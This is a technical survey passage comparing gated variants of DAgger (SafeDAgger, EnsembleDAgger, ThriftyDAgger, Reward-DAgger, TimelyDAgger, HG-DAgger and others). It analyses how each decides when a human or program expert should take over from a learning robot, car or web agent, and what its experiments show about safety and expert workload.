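SafeDAgger collected 30,000 labels in each of the first two rounds and 10,000 in the third. DAgger collected up to 390,000 per round, then kept a random selection of the same size as SafeDAgger's. In the conference version, *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving*, Zhang and Cho say that DAgger made up to 39 times as many queries. That ratio applies to the last round; over all three it is at most about 17. Even 17 overstates SafeDAgger's advantage, because DAgger could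 have chosen its random frames before asking for labels and so needed only 70,000 labels in total. SafeDAgger's faster learning from equal numbers of examples is better evidence that its selection helps.

The experiment provides less evidence about harm during training. Zhang and Cho measured damage in test drives, so their claim that SafeDAgger avoids catastrophic experiences while learning rests on how well the gate worked in those drives. The expert was also a program that could take over instantly, which no human can do. In another run, they trained the classifier to predict the deviation one second ahead and saw a similar trend.

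In sample images, the classifier seemed to flag other cars and the approach to sharp bends. A steering error is likely to do damage in those places, so deviation was a reasonable substitute for danger on these tracks. Zhang and Cho say that SafeDAgger keeps much of DAgger's theoretical guarantee if τ rises gradually. But once τ exceeds every possible deviation, the gate never intervenes, and the car has no more protection than under plain DAgger.

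### Adding a test of confidence

A learner's action can match the expert's closely by luck. A policy that was never trained on a particular junction may still output the correct steering angle there, and a gate based only on the deviation will let it keep driving into a region its training didn't cover. DropoutDAgger therefore also tests how consistent the learner's actions are. Its network is trained with *dropout*, which switches off a random fraction of the network's units on each pass. Running the network N times on the same image, with different units off each time, gives N different actions.

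```
DropoutDAgger, in state s
    sample actions a₁ … a_N from the learner
    share ← fraction of the samples within τ of expert(s)
    if share ≥ p: execute the average of a₁ … a_N
    else: execute expert(s)
    add (s, expert(s)) to the data
```

Menda and colleagues used τ = 0.3 and p = 0.6 in their experiment with a simulated running robot, so with ten samples, at least six would have to lie close to the expert's action. Widely scattered samples fail this test even if their average is right. When they added noise to the robot's observations, DropoutDAgger was the only method that let the learner act without reducing the reward earned during training. They also simulated a car leaving a 100-metre-wide room through a 20-metre exit, guided by noisy distance readings. In that simulation, a rule that used only the true deviation was as safe as DropoutDAgger but trained a worse learner.

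*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) replaces dropout with an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting values. It also splits the test into two conditions. The *discrepancy rule* limits the squared distance between the ensemble's average action and the expert's action. The *doubt rule* limits the variance of the ensemble's actions to a threshold χ.

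```
EnsembleDAgger, in state s
    m, v ← mean and variance of the ensemble's actions
    if (m − expert(s))² ≤ τ and v ≤ χ
        execute m
    else
        execute expert(s)
    add (s, expert(s)) to the data
```

### Why doubt might track danger

The two thresholds limit the learner's deviation from the expert and its doubt, and neither refers to a crash or a fall. Menda and colleagues connect doubt to danger by assuming that competent experts keep a margin between themselves and failure, so their recordings contain few states close to it. A state unlike the recordings is therefore more likely to be near failure than a familiar one. The variance of the ensemble is low near labelled states and tends to grow further away, so it can serve as a rough measure of nearness to failure that requires no model of the machine. Near failure, only a small departure from the expert's action is tolerable,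 so the permitted deviation should shrink as doubt grows. Two fixed thresholds do this crudely by letting the learner deviate by up to τ while its doubt is below χ, and not letting it act at all above that.

Even if the assumption holds, it implies only that unfamiliar states are more dangerous on average. Suppose a car spends 95% of its time in familiar states, of which 1% are dangerous, and 5% in unfamiliar states, of which 20% are dangerous. Unfamiliar states are then 20 times as likely to be dangerous, but a gate that calls the human in every unfamiliar state would still catch only about half of the dangerous moments, and 80% of its calls would be unnecessary.

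A place can be both familiar and dangerous, such as a narrow bridge without a railing on the driver's daily route. Hundreds of recordings cover the bridge and the networks predict nearly the same steering angle, so the doubt rule lets the learner drive, even if that angle is far from the expert's. Menda and colleagues acknowledge such cases, which they call bottlenecks, where the expert must often pass close to failure to reach the goal. The discrepancy rule can limit the error on the bridge, but only if τ is small enough that the errors it allows are safe there.

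A learner's doubt can trigger a handover even when there is no danger. An empty car park under fresh snow is harmless at walking pace, but the images look like nothing in the data, so the networks disagree and the human has to take over. Similar false alarms can occur with robots. In *WISER-RL* (2026), a trigger that measured disagreement between sampled action sequences flagged failing attempts, but could also flag successful attempts in which the policy had low confidence. *MoE-DAgger* (2026) uses a policy made of several specialised parts and measures uncertainty about which part should act. Its gate takes the phases of the task into account when interpreting that uncertainty, since it may rise when a robot moves from one phase to the next without being in trouble.

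Ensemble variance can also stay low in unfamiliar states, because networks with the same architecture and training data may make the same wrong guess. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) describes experiments that used ensemble variance as a training signal, with a penalty when it exceeded a high percentile of the variance on the expert's own data. For one class of learners, the variance often stayed below this threshold, so the signal was almost always positive. A designer can't tell from low variance alone whether the learner is keeping to familiar states or the ensemble is failing to detect unfamiliar ones.

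### The pendulum and the running robot

The clearest test of the doubt rule uses a simulated pendulum that the controller must balance upright. Its motor has limited torque, so even the expert cannot recover from some angles and speeds. Menda and colleagues counted a training run as a failure if the pendulum entered one of those states, which is a catastrophe as defined earlier. The learner was an ensemble of ten networks.

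Both rules were first adjusted to let the learner act in an equal share of all states. Under the doubt rule these states lay around the labelled ones, while under the discrepancy rule they were scattered, because the trained networks' average action matches the expert's by chance in arbitrary places, including dangerous ones. With the doubt rule, the learner typically drove the pendulum to the edge of the familiar region, where the expert took over and labelled the states just beyond. With the discrepancy rule, it rarely left the expert's usual path, so it collected little data that behaviour cloning would not have collected.

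They then fixed the thresholds in advance and repeated six rounds of training 30 times:

| Rule | Failures during training | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt rule, χ = 0.001 | None in 30 repetitions | Fastest |
| Discrepancy rule, τ = 0.1 | Some | Slower |
| Discrepancy rule, τ = 0.05 | Some, but fewer than at τ = 0.1 | Slower than at τ = 0.1 |

None of the 30 repetitions had a failure, but at the 95% confidence level the true probability of a failure during the six rounds could still be as high as 9.5%. At these settings, the doubt rule also let the learner act in far fewer states, which may explain some of its safety. This restriction can't explain the faster learning, because a stricter rule normally gives the learner less to learn from.

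The other test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 18 sensor readings and six motor commands. An ensemble of five networks trained for seven rounds. Each round added one episode of at most 100 steps, and the experimenters repeated every setting 100 times. They varied χ from 0.02 to 0.5 and τ from 0.2 to 5. For any given loss of reward during training, the doubt rule produced a better learner than the discrepancy rule. Requiring both conditions always earned more reward during training than either rule alone, but it improved the learner itself at only one setting (τ = 0.5, χ = 0.05), and slightly.

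Menda and colleagues point out that HalfCheetah has no defined failures, so a higher reward during training is only indirect evidence of safety. Only the pendulum tests danger directly, and the central assumption holds there almost by design, because the expert's runs end at the balance point and the states of no return lie far from it. Menda and colleagues attribute the doubt rule's success to their test systems satisfying this assumption. The experiments support the gate for systems that satisfy it, but do not show how common such systems are.

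Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, test how well several gates distinguish failing runs from successful ones. They ran a policy 200 times on each of four simulated robot-arm tasks and evaluated the gates on 150 of those runs. They scored each gate by balanced accuracy, the average of how often it fires on failing runs and how often it does not fire on successful ones. Their own gate does not use the policy's uncertainty. A separate model estimates from camera images how much of the task is complete, and the gate calls the human when progress falls sharply or stalls. Its best balanced accuracy was at least 0.96 on every task, higher than that of any other gate, including two that used only the policy's uncertainty. However, a gate that reacts to lost progress may fire only after the robot has, for example, dropped a glass, while the policy's uncertainty is a less accurate signal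 of failure but can appear early enough to prevent it.

### What the gate costs the expert

SafeDAgger does not query the expert at steps that its classifier labels safe. Like DropoutDAgger, EnsembleDAgger as originally tested needs the expert at every step. Its expert acts when the variance is above χ and supplies an action for comparison when it is below. *CubeDAgger* (Kobayashi, 2025), a later extension of EnsembleDAgger, also describes an expert who gives an action at every step.

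Menda and colleagues suggest that the method saves queries because it needs to compare the learner's action with the expert's only when the learner is confident. But the expert also acts during takeovers, so the saving disappears if those count as expert effort. To save labels, a designer would have to drop the discrepancy rule and call the expert only when the variance is high. If the learner were in doubt 10% of the time, the expert would supply only 100 actions on a 1,000-step drive. But the car would lose the protection that matters on the narrow bridge, and the learner would train on fewer labels than in the experiments, where the expert labelled every state.

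### Setting the thresholds

Zhang and Cho chose τ so that roughly 20% of the initial examples would count as unsafe. This controls how often the expert drives at first, but a learner with larger errors would get a larger τ and so a laxer standard. For DropoutDAgger, Menda and colleagues tried a grid of values and kept the best. Testing bad thresholds is harmless in a simulator, but on a real vehicle it could cause the accidents the threshold is meant to prevent. Menda and colleagues give no method for setting τ and χ in EnsembleDAgger. HG-DAgger, a related method in which a human decides when to intervene, learns a doubt threshold from experience with that human.

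The variance threshold is harder to choose, because nobody knows in advance how much a particular set of networks will disagree. Kobayashi controls the disagreement during training. If the threshold is two degrees of steering, training pushes the worst network's error on the recorded states below two degrees, while preventing all the networks from matching the expert exactly. The disagreement then stays under the threshold on states like those in the data, so a larger disagreement suggests an unfamiliar state. The designer still has to decide whether two degrees is safe.

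Kobayashi also objects to switching control between the learner and the human. The human may react late when the gate hands over control, and a sudden jump from the learner's command to the human's can make a moving robot lose its balance. CubeDAgger therefore executes a weighted compromise between the expert's action and the ensemble's actions. In a test that started from an untrained policy, a human expert taught a four-legged robot to scoop up balls with an attached net in 30 minutes of interaction.

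A threshold that suits one version of the learner may not suit the next. Li and colleagues criticise gates that rely on the policy's own uncertainty because they may need recalibrating after each round of training. In the pendulum experiment, fixed thresholds gave the learner more control as it improved, which is the desired behaviour. But giving it more control would be dangerous if the networks became more confident without becoming more accurate.

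### When the expert changes

The gates described so far measure familiarity against past data, which can become out of date. Suppose the human driver has always parked on the left side of a yard and now wants the car on the right. The yard looks the same, so all the networks still steer left with high confidence. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) designed ConformalDAgger for such cases in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*. It puts an interval around the learner's predicted action and adjusts the interval's width whenever the expert supplies the true action.

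```
ConformalDAgger, in state s
    if the interval is wider than τ, or the human steps in
        execute expert(s)
        add (s, expert(s)) to the data
        if expert(s) was outside the interval: widen it
        else: narrow it slightly
    else
        execute learner(s)
```

The size of each adjustment depends on α, the share of expert actions that the designer will allow to fall outside the interval. For α = 0.1, an expert action outside the interval widens it by nine units and one inside narrows it by one unit, so the width settles where about one action in ten falls outside. The expert does not act at every step, so the method divides each adjustment by the probability of getting feedback at that step. Zhao and colleagues prove that the long-run share of misses approaches α for any sequence of states and actions. They caution that the guarantee applies in the limit, while a robot's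 runs are finite. The guarantee covers all expert actions together, so the misses could still fall mostly in dangerous states.

In a simulated test of ConformalDAgger, a robot arm learned from ten demonstrations to place a cup at a goal, and the simulated expert later moved the goal. Before the change, the expert intervened at about 20% of steps. In the first round after it, the expert intervened at about 60% of steps with ConformalDAgger and about 30% with EnsembleDAgger. LazyDAgger, a variant of SafeDAgger with a stricter threshold for returning control to the learner, used more expert help than ConformalDAgger. ConformalDAgger's benefit was specific to changes in what the expert wanted. All the methods performed similarly when the expert stayed the same, and ConformalDAgger had no clear advantage over EnsembleDAgger when the robot started from a new position.

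In a physical test, a robot arm learned from 50 demonstrations to wipe a marker line off a whiteboard in a straight stroke. The human then switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger asked for more help than EnsembleDAgger or SafeDAgger did, and its retrained robot made a clearer zigzag.

Two features of the experiments made it easier for the learner to adapt. The human intervened at about 20% of steps whether or not the learner asked. Without these unprompted corrections, a learner with a narrow interval would ask few questions, receive few labels and so keep its interval narrow. The experimenters also limited the training data to the most recent examples, which gradually removed labels for the old goal. Plain DAgger keeps all its data, which would then contain contradictory labels for the same states. Zhao and colleagues still tuned the threshold τ by hand, choosing a value that led to few questions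 before the expert changed.

### Ensembles that repair themselves

All of these gates need an expert who is present when the learner gets into difficulty. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) covers learning both with and without an expert present. Its networks are recurrent, meaning that they carry information from one step to the next, and they can learn after every step instead of between rounds. When an expert is present, the system uses EnsembleDAgger's two conditions. On a simulated humanoid, the best version earned an average reward of 8,674, close to the 8,825 of the best EnsembleDAgger version that trained in batches. A simpler type of recurrent network reached only 3,045. Lemmel and colleagues do not report failures during training.

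When no expert is available, the ensemble generates its own labels. During training, each network receives a different random selection of the sensor readings, so a broken sensor affects only the networks that use it. Each network outputs an action and a variance, and the system combines the actions, giving more weight to those with lower variance. If one network proposes 2 degrees of steering with a variance of 0.01 and another proposes 10 degrees with a variance of 0.09, the combined angle is 2.8 degrees. The system then trains every network towards the combined action, applying the strongest correction to those with the highest variance.

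Lemmel and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot by adding a constant error to one joint-angle reading. Without further learning, none of the ensembles could still walk. Over 100 episodes of self-training, ensembles whose networks each saw 50% or 70% of the readings recovered to near their original performance, but an ensemble whose networks saw every reading did not recover. When a sensor failed completely, the 50% version recovered only partly.

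The method needs enough unaffected networks to provide a good label. If ten networks each see a random half of the readings, one broken sensor leaves five of them unaffected on average. Two broken sensors leave 2.5, and five leave about 0.3, at which point the ensemble may be training itself towards a mistake. Lemmel and colleagues have not tested the method with several kinds of sensor fault at once, or on a physical robot. The machine also has to recover while it is malfunctioning. The simulated robot had 100 episodes to relearn how to walk, with a reset after each, but a real one could damage a leg in the first episode.

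## Predicting failure, timing the request and keeping to a budget

A gate based on deviation or doubt takes no account of whether the learner was really going to fail, or of what it costs to interrupt the expert. Suppose the learner will fail with probability p if it carries on, and the expert would prevent that failure with probability q. If a failure costs C and a call for help costs c, the call is worth making when

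p × q × C > c.

With a call cost of 5, a failure cost of 1,000 and an expert who prevents nine failures in ten, the learner should ask whenever its chance of failing exceeds about 0.6%. If a failure costs only 10, it should ask when that chance exceeds about 56%. The methods in this section each deal with part of this rule. LazyDAgger lowers the cost of calling, ThriftyDAgger and Reward-DAgger look for signs that the learner is likely to fail, and a method for web agents estimates how likely the expert is to prevent a failure. None of them includes the cost of a failure, so they treat a dropped sponge and a broken arm as equally serious.

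### LazyDAgger: fewer and longer takeovers

When the predictions of SafeDAgger's classifier hover around the threshold, control can pass back and forth several times in a few seconds. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, include this flicker in the expert's workload. If one change of control takes as long as L actions, the workload is

L × (changes of control) + (expert actions).

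Ten takeovers of two actions each involve 20 changes of control, for a total burden of 20L + 20. Two takeovers of ten actions each give the same number of labels but involve only four changes of control, so the burden is 4L + 20. At L = 5, the burdens are 120 and 40.

LazyDAgger hands control to the expert in the same way as SafeDAgger but returns it differently. While the expert is driving, the expert's action is available, so the system can compare it directly with the learner's instead of using the classifier's prediction. The threshold for returning control to the learner can also be stricter than the threshold for calling the expert. For example, a car might hand control to the human when the predicted steering error exceeds five degrees, and take it back only when the measured error drops below one degree. An error of three degrees then doesn't trigger a switch in either direction.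 Engineers call this *hysteresis*, and thermostats use it to avoid switching a boiler on and off every minute.

During training, LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the expert's actions so that the data cover more of the surrounding states. The machine carries out the noisy action, but the label is the action the expert intended. On a real road, this would add steering errors just when the gate had switched control to the expert.

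On three simulated walking and running robots, with a trained program as the expert, LazyDAgger made 79%, 56% and 46% fewer changes of control than SafeDAgger. On the four-legged robot, LazyDAgger needed more expert actions than SafeDAgger, but its learner also performed better. LazyDAgger's total workload was lower on the first robot at any L, on the second when L was above 4.3, and on the third when L was above 7.6. LazyDAgger therefore helps little when the expert can take over almost instantly.

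Hoque and colleagues also tested both gates on a physical robot that had to smooth, align and fold a crumpled cloth. A human expert helped, but the policy did not learn from this help. The robot succeeded in two of ten attempts with SafeDAgger's gate and eight of ten with LazyDAgger's. With LazyDAgger's gate, control changed hands 21 times instead of 53, and the expert took 43 actions instead of 34. The two thresholds were equal and no noise was added, so the improvement must have come from measuring the error during a takeover instead of predicting it. SafeDAgger tended to end takeovers too soon, and five of its attempts reached the 15-action limit. Its other three failures, and both of LazyDAgger's, occurred because the robot did not ask for help when its action was far from the expert's.

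Hoque and colleagues measured reward and task completion but did not count damage. They also had to choose the thresholds by repeating experiments with different values, which they acknowledge wastes the expert's time.

### ThriftyDAgger: the chance of finishing the task

EnsembleDAgger's doubt rule gives no protection in places that are familiar but dangerous, such as the narrow bridge that the driver crosses every day. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) keeps EnsembleDAgger's ensemble variance as its test of novelty and adds a test for such places based on *risk*, the estimated probability that the learner will not complete the task from the current state.

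The risk estimate is 1 − Q, where Q is a network that takes a state and an action and predicts the chance that the learner will go on to reach the goal. In a goal state, the training target for Q is 1. In any other state, the target is 0.9999 times the network's own estimate for the next state and the action the learner would take there. Repeated training passes the value of the goal back through the states that lead to it. The factor of 0.9999 makes quick success slightly more valuable, but it lowers the estimate by less than 2% over a 175-step episode.

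One control cycle works as follows:

```
ThriftyDAgger, in state s
    if the learner has control
        if novelty(s) > n or risk(s) > r_high
            give control to the expert
    if the expert has control
        execute expert(s)
        add (s, expert(s)) to the data
        if learner(s) is close to expert(s) and risk(s) < r_low
            return control to the learner from the next step
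    else
        execute learner(s)
```

Suppose r_high is 0.4 and r_low is 0.1. At the start of the bridge, novelty is low but risk is 0.6, so the human takes over. Halfway across, the learner's steering matches the human's, but risk is still 0.3, so the human keeps control. On the far side, risk falls to 0.05 and the learner drives again.

The designer chooses a target rate of requests, such as 1% of steps, and the system uses it to set these limits. For a 1% target, it sets n and r_high so that 1% of the states the learner has visited so far lie above each limit. It sets r_low to the median risk, and updates the limits after every episode. Either test can trigger a request, so a 1% target allows requests on up to about 2% of steps.

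This makes the expert's workload easier to plan, but it makes safety depend on the expert's availability. The limits are ranks rather than fixed levels of risk, so a learner in trouble in 30% of its states gets roughly the same number of calls as one in trouble in 1% of them. A fixed level of risk would lead to many calls at first and few later.

### Failures during ThriftyDAgger's training

The main simulated task was to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. A human gave 30 demonstrations, then helped using a keyboard during 10,000 further steps for each method. An episode failed if the ring was not on the peg after 175 steps. The comparison included HG-DAgger, which needs the human to watch throughout. The expert actions reported below exclude the initial demonstrations.

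| Method | Takeovers | Expert actions | Training episodes completed | Final policy's success alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 48 of 73 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 37 of 67 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 83 of 83 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 76 of 86 | 73% |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty test only | 87 | 936 | 72 of 81 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk test only | 60 | 2,555 | 62 of 80 | 49% |

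ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy, and it requested help 84 times, at about 1.4% of the steps when the learner was in control. But the expert was in control for 42% of all steps, because an average takeover lasted 49 actions. The budget limits how often the learner interrupts the expert, but not how long each takeover lasts. ThriftyDAgger also trained its policy on far more labels than the other methods did, which may explain part of its advantage.

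HG-DAgger was safer during training. A watching human prevented every failure, while ThriftyDAgger failed in 10 of 86 episodes. The risk test did not visibly reduce ThriftyDAgger's failures. The failure rate was 11% with the novelty test alone and 12% with both tests, although the expert did less than a quarter of the work with novelty alone. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the risk test mainly improved the training data.

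Failure here means not finishing the task, so a ring wedged against the peg counts the same as a ring thrown across the room. Neither does lasting harm in a simulator. The simulation also paused whenever the human had control and had not yet pressed a key, so a slow reaction could not cause an accident.

The physical test used a surgical robot to thread a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, guided by camera images. After 25 demonstrations and 1,500 further steps, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded alone in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger's in 10, while a cloned policy never succeeded. With a human available to help, both interactive methods succeeded every time. The two-attempt difference is too small to rank them, but the result matters because ThriftyDAgger performed similarly without a human deciding when to step in.

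The saving in attention was clearer when ten volunteers each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. They completed an average of 9.2 robot tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger, 5.1 with LazyDAgger and 3.0 with SafeDAgger, and also found the most matching cards with ThriftyDAgger. With HG-DAgger they did not play the game, because they had to watch all three robots, but still completed only 5.1 tasks. Robots that needed help at the same time had to queue, which is acceptable for an arm holding a ring but would be dangerous for a car on a motorway.

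### Reward-DAgger: noticing lost progress

ThriftyDAgger has to train a new risk network for each task and update it as the learner changes. Reward-DAgger, Li and colleagues' gate for lost or stalled progress, avoids this with a general model trained in advance on many robot tasks. The model receives the camera images so far and an instruction such as "stack the red block on top of the blue block", and scores progress from 0 to 1.

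The gate checks these estimates over two periods. The short window covers the latest 75 estimates and detects sudden losses, such as a dropped block. The long window covers 225 and detects a robot that is getting nowhere, for instance because it keeps missing its grasp. For both, the gate calculates the *Spearman correlation* between time and progress. This is 1 if progress rises at every step, −1 if it falls at every step, and near 0 if it has no trend. The gate calls the expert if either condition holds:

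- the short-window correlation is below −0.9, and progress is at least 0.05 below its highest value in that window
- the long-window correlation is below 0

The minimum drop prevents false alarms, because correlation doesn't measure the size of a fall. Steady falls from 0.60 to 0.58 and from 0.60 to 0.20 both have a correlation of −1, but only the second triggers a call.

Neither test can flag a failure until its window is full, so the robot has no protection during the first 75 estimates. After that, the designer has to trade accuracy against speed. On four simulated tasks, with settings that gave a balanced accuracy of at least 80%, the tests flagged failing runs after an average of 18 to 22% of the maximum episode length. At 95%, this rose to between 30 and 45%. Li and colleagues accept that this delay limits the method's use where the stakes are high or recovery is difficult.

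The physical tests used the settings chosen in simulation. A large pretrained policy controlled a robot arm, and a human took over by remote control. The table gives success rates without human help, before and after two rounds of training. Diff-DAgger is a gate that uses the policy's training loss to measure uncertainty.

| Task | Before training | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
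| Stack two blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread from toaster to bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Take two objects out of a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so a single attempt changes it by five percentage points, and many of the differences could be due to chance. The more reliable finding is that Reward-DAgger improved the policy on all four tasks without new thresholds.

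Li and colleagues also report *return on human effort*, the success rate with help divided by 1 plus the share of episodes that needed help. This metric is a poor guide to safety. A robot that never asks and fails in 40% of episodes scores 0.60, the same as a robot that asks in half of its episodes and fails in only 10%.

Li and colleagues' physical tests partly account for irreversible failure. A human judged whether the robot's situation was still recoverable when the gate fired, and a call that came too late did not count as a success. The simulated training avoided the issue by using tasks on which the expert program could consistently recover from common failures.

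### Asking too early and asking too late

Waiting to call the human has opposite effects on the two probabilities in the rule for calling. As a car drifts towards a ditch, it becomes easier to tell that the learner will fail, but the human becomes less likely to be able to prevent the failure. A late call may leave no time for a correction, even if the human reacts quickly. An early call is safer, but the human may spend most of the takeover driving where the learner already drives well.

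In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how this timing affects the training data. In one simulated task, a robot had to open a drawer and take out an object lying at an unfamiliar angle. The robot could already open the drawer, so it needed to learn only the grasp. For each of six fixed takeover times, they trained a copy of the same policy on the same number of expert actions. The trained policy succeeded in 42% of tests when the expert took over immediately and in 78% when the expert took over at step 80, because more of the expert's actions then dealt with the grasp.

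Late takeovers also produced poor data. Zhao and colleagues simulated a human supervisor with a rule that called the expert once a failure had occurred. In 12 of 15 combinations of task and policy, the resulting policy did worse than one trained on the same number of actions from complete demonstrations. In a late takeover, the expert starts by undoing a mistake, and the data may miss the part of the task the learner should have copied.

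The cause of the failure may explain why this result differs from the kart experiments, where the learner needed labels from its own mistakes. The kart learner lacked examples of recovery, while the robot at the drawer needed to learn the grasp itself and learned less from recovering after a bad one.

TimelyDAgger is meant to automatically find a good moment for the expert to take over. It works with *vision-language-action models*, large policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One part of such a model interprets the scene and passes a long list of numbers to another part, which chooses the action. Zhao and colleagues record these lists for the demonstrations and use principal component analysis to find the main directions in which they vary. During a run, they measure how much of the current list lies outside these directions. If that amount is above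 a threshold, the expert takes over until the end of the episode.

To set the threshold, they take the largest remainder in each of a set of successful runs and choose a high percentile of those values. At the 95th percentile, about one successful run in 20 would trigger a needless call. After each takeover, they adjust the threshold according to the expert's first few actions:

- If the expert reverses the robot's last movement, the call probably came too late, and the threshold goes down.
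- If there was no reversal and the policy would have done much the same as the expert, the call probably came too early, and the threshold goes up.
- Otherwise the threshold stays the same.

Policies trained with TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate in 13 of the 15 combinations. In a physical test, a robot had to pick up a cable, pass it between its grippers and plug it into a board in an unfamiliar position. TimelyDAgger again did best, although the comparison used selected sequences of 30 consecutive trials for each method.

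Each adjustment raises or lowers the threshold by the same proportion, so the threshold settles when late and early calls are equally common. That may suit data collection, but it is a bad balance if a late call can wreck the robot. A designer could make each downward adjustment 20 times as strong, which would lead to about 20 early calls for every late one. The experiments can't show how much this caution would help, because the simulated expert was assumed to be able to finish the task from any takeover state. The success rates therefore measure how useful the data were, but not the harm a late takeover might do.

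### Web agents: can the teacher solve it?

A program that fills in forms and clicks through websites must also choose when to ask its expert, which is often a larger and more expensive AI model that can itself fail. *When and What to Teach* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to teach a much smaller model. GPT-4o solved only 84 of 125 tasks in the MiniWoB benchmark and 73 of 150 in the TimeWarp benchmark, so calling it after every failure would waste many of the calls.

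The gate keeps a record of past calls and whether the teacher succeeded. When the learner fails a new task, the gate finds the most similar tasks in the record and calculates the teacher's success rate on them, giving more weight to closer matches. Suppose three past tasks have weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the teacher solved only the second. The estimate is 0.5 / 1.5, or 33%. The threshold was 35% on MiniWoB and 30% on TimeWarp, so the gate would call the teacher on TimeWarp but not on MiniWoB. If the record holds too few similar tasks, the gate calls the teacher anyway.

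To test the gate separately, Zhang and colleagues replayed 111 failures from TimeWarp, of which the teacher could solve 40. The gate called the teacher for 85 of the failures, including 35 of those 40. Choosing 85 failures at random would include about 31, so the gain is modest. The full method also trains on only the most informative steps of each attempt. Compared with calling the teacher after every failure, it made 22.6% fewer calls on average and used about half as much computing for training. Success stayed about the same with one training method, but with the other the learner solved four fewer tasks on each benchmark. A stronger teacher would fail less often, so there would be fewer wasted calls to avoid.

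This gate cannot prevent harm, because it operates only after the learner has failed. The teacher then attempts the task separately to provide an example, which does not undo mistakes such as an email the learner sent to the wrong person. Zhang and colleagues count whether the learner succeeds at its first attempt, and do not distinguish an unfinished form from an unwanted purchase. A low estimate of the teacher's chance of success is a sensible reason to skip a call when collecting examples, but before an irreversible action it would be a reason to stop.

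*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh et al., 2025) provides a benchmark for a harder version of the problem. The learner has no contact with the expert during training, so it cannot build up a record of the expert's successes beforehand, as the web agent does during its run of tasks. It has to decide when to yield control after deployment, when conditions have changed.

### Learning to predict failure without failing

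A model that predicts failure usually needs examples of failure, which is a problem when its purpose is to avoid them. If every recording ended at the goal, ThriftyDAgger's risk network would have no example of a state from which the learner fails to reach it. The learner therefore ran test episodes in which it could fail, ten every 2,000 steps in the ring task and five every 500 steps in the cable task. The 10,000 training steps in the ring experiment exclude these episodes, so the ten failures reported for training do not include any from the tests. A policy cloned from 45 demonstrations completed the ring task only 24% of the time, so most of the early test episodes probably failed.

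LazyDAgger does not need examples of failure, because its classifier learns to predict deviation from the expert. The web agent's gate needs failures by both learner and teacher. It learns only from the calls it makes, so a few unlucky results can lead it to give up on a type of task that the teacher could often solve.

Reward-DAgger uses a pretrained progress model, and its gate needs no training on failures. However, Li and colleagues chose the gate's thresholds using simulated runs that included many failures. Thresholds chosen on three tasks together transferred reliably to other tasks, but those chosen on a single task did not.

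TimelyDAgger sets its first threshold from successful runs alone. These can be used to estimate how often the gate will raise a false alarm, but not how often it will miss a failure. The later adjustments provide some of that information, since a reversal by the expert is evidence of a late call, but they depend on the robot getting into difficulty and the expert rescuing it. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 runs, it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and if that failure is catastrophic, the harm is done before the threshold can be adjusted for it.

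## When a human takes over or blocks an action

A gate that predicts failure needs thresholds and, usually, examples of failure. A designer can avoid needing either by having a human watch the learner and decide when to step in. The human can take the controls for a while, or veto a single action before the learner carries it out. Either way, the human has to watch the whole time and notice trouble early enough to stop it.

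### HG-DAgger: who holds the controls

Plain DAgger is awkward for human experts. A person who turns a disconnected steering wheel gets no feedback from the car. If control switches at random between human and learner, the steering seems to lag. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, compare this with the experience of pilots, who tend to overcorrect when they sense that they have only partial control of an aircraft. Repeated overcorrection can make the aircraft oscillate. Switching between two policies can also destabilise a system that either would keep stable alone.

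HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, gives the human undivided control from the moment of takeover until he or she hands it back:

```
HG-DAgger, in state s
    if the human has taken control
        execute human(s)
        add (s, human(s)) to the data
    else
        execute learner(s)
```

The training data contains only the demonstrations used to train the first policy and the human's actions during takeovers. It excludes stretches where the learner drove acceptably.

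Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane, one-way road where the learner had to weave between stationary cars, placed about every 30 metres in randomly chosen lanes. Every method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 human labels, and each of five further rounds added at most 2,000 more. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than behaviour cloning or DAgger. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner was driving more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag had made the human's labels worse, but they did not test this.

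They also trained policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. A safety driver monitored the car. The expert had a separate steering wheel and turned it to take control, then pressed a button to give control back. In tests of about a kilometre without the expert's help, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that the data are too few for firm conclusions. At the 95% confidence level, a kilometre without a collision is compatible with a true rate of up to three collisions per kilometre. These figures come from policies driving alone, so they do not measure harm during training.

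### A doubt threshold from the moments of takeover

HG-DAgger also learns a doubt threshold from the human's takeovers. Its learner is an ensemble, as in EnsembleDAgger, and its doubt is a single number that combines the variances of the ensemble's steering and speed commands. HG-DAgger logs this number whenever the human takes over. It sets the threshold to the mean of the last quarter of the log, because the learner at that stage is most like the final one.

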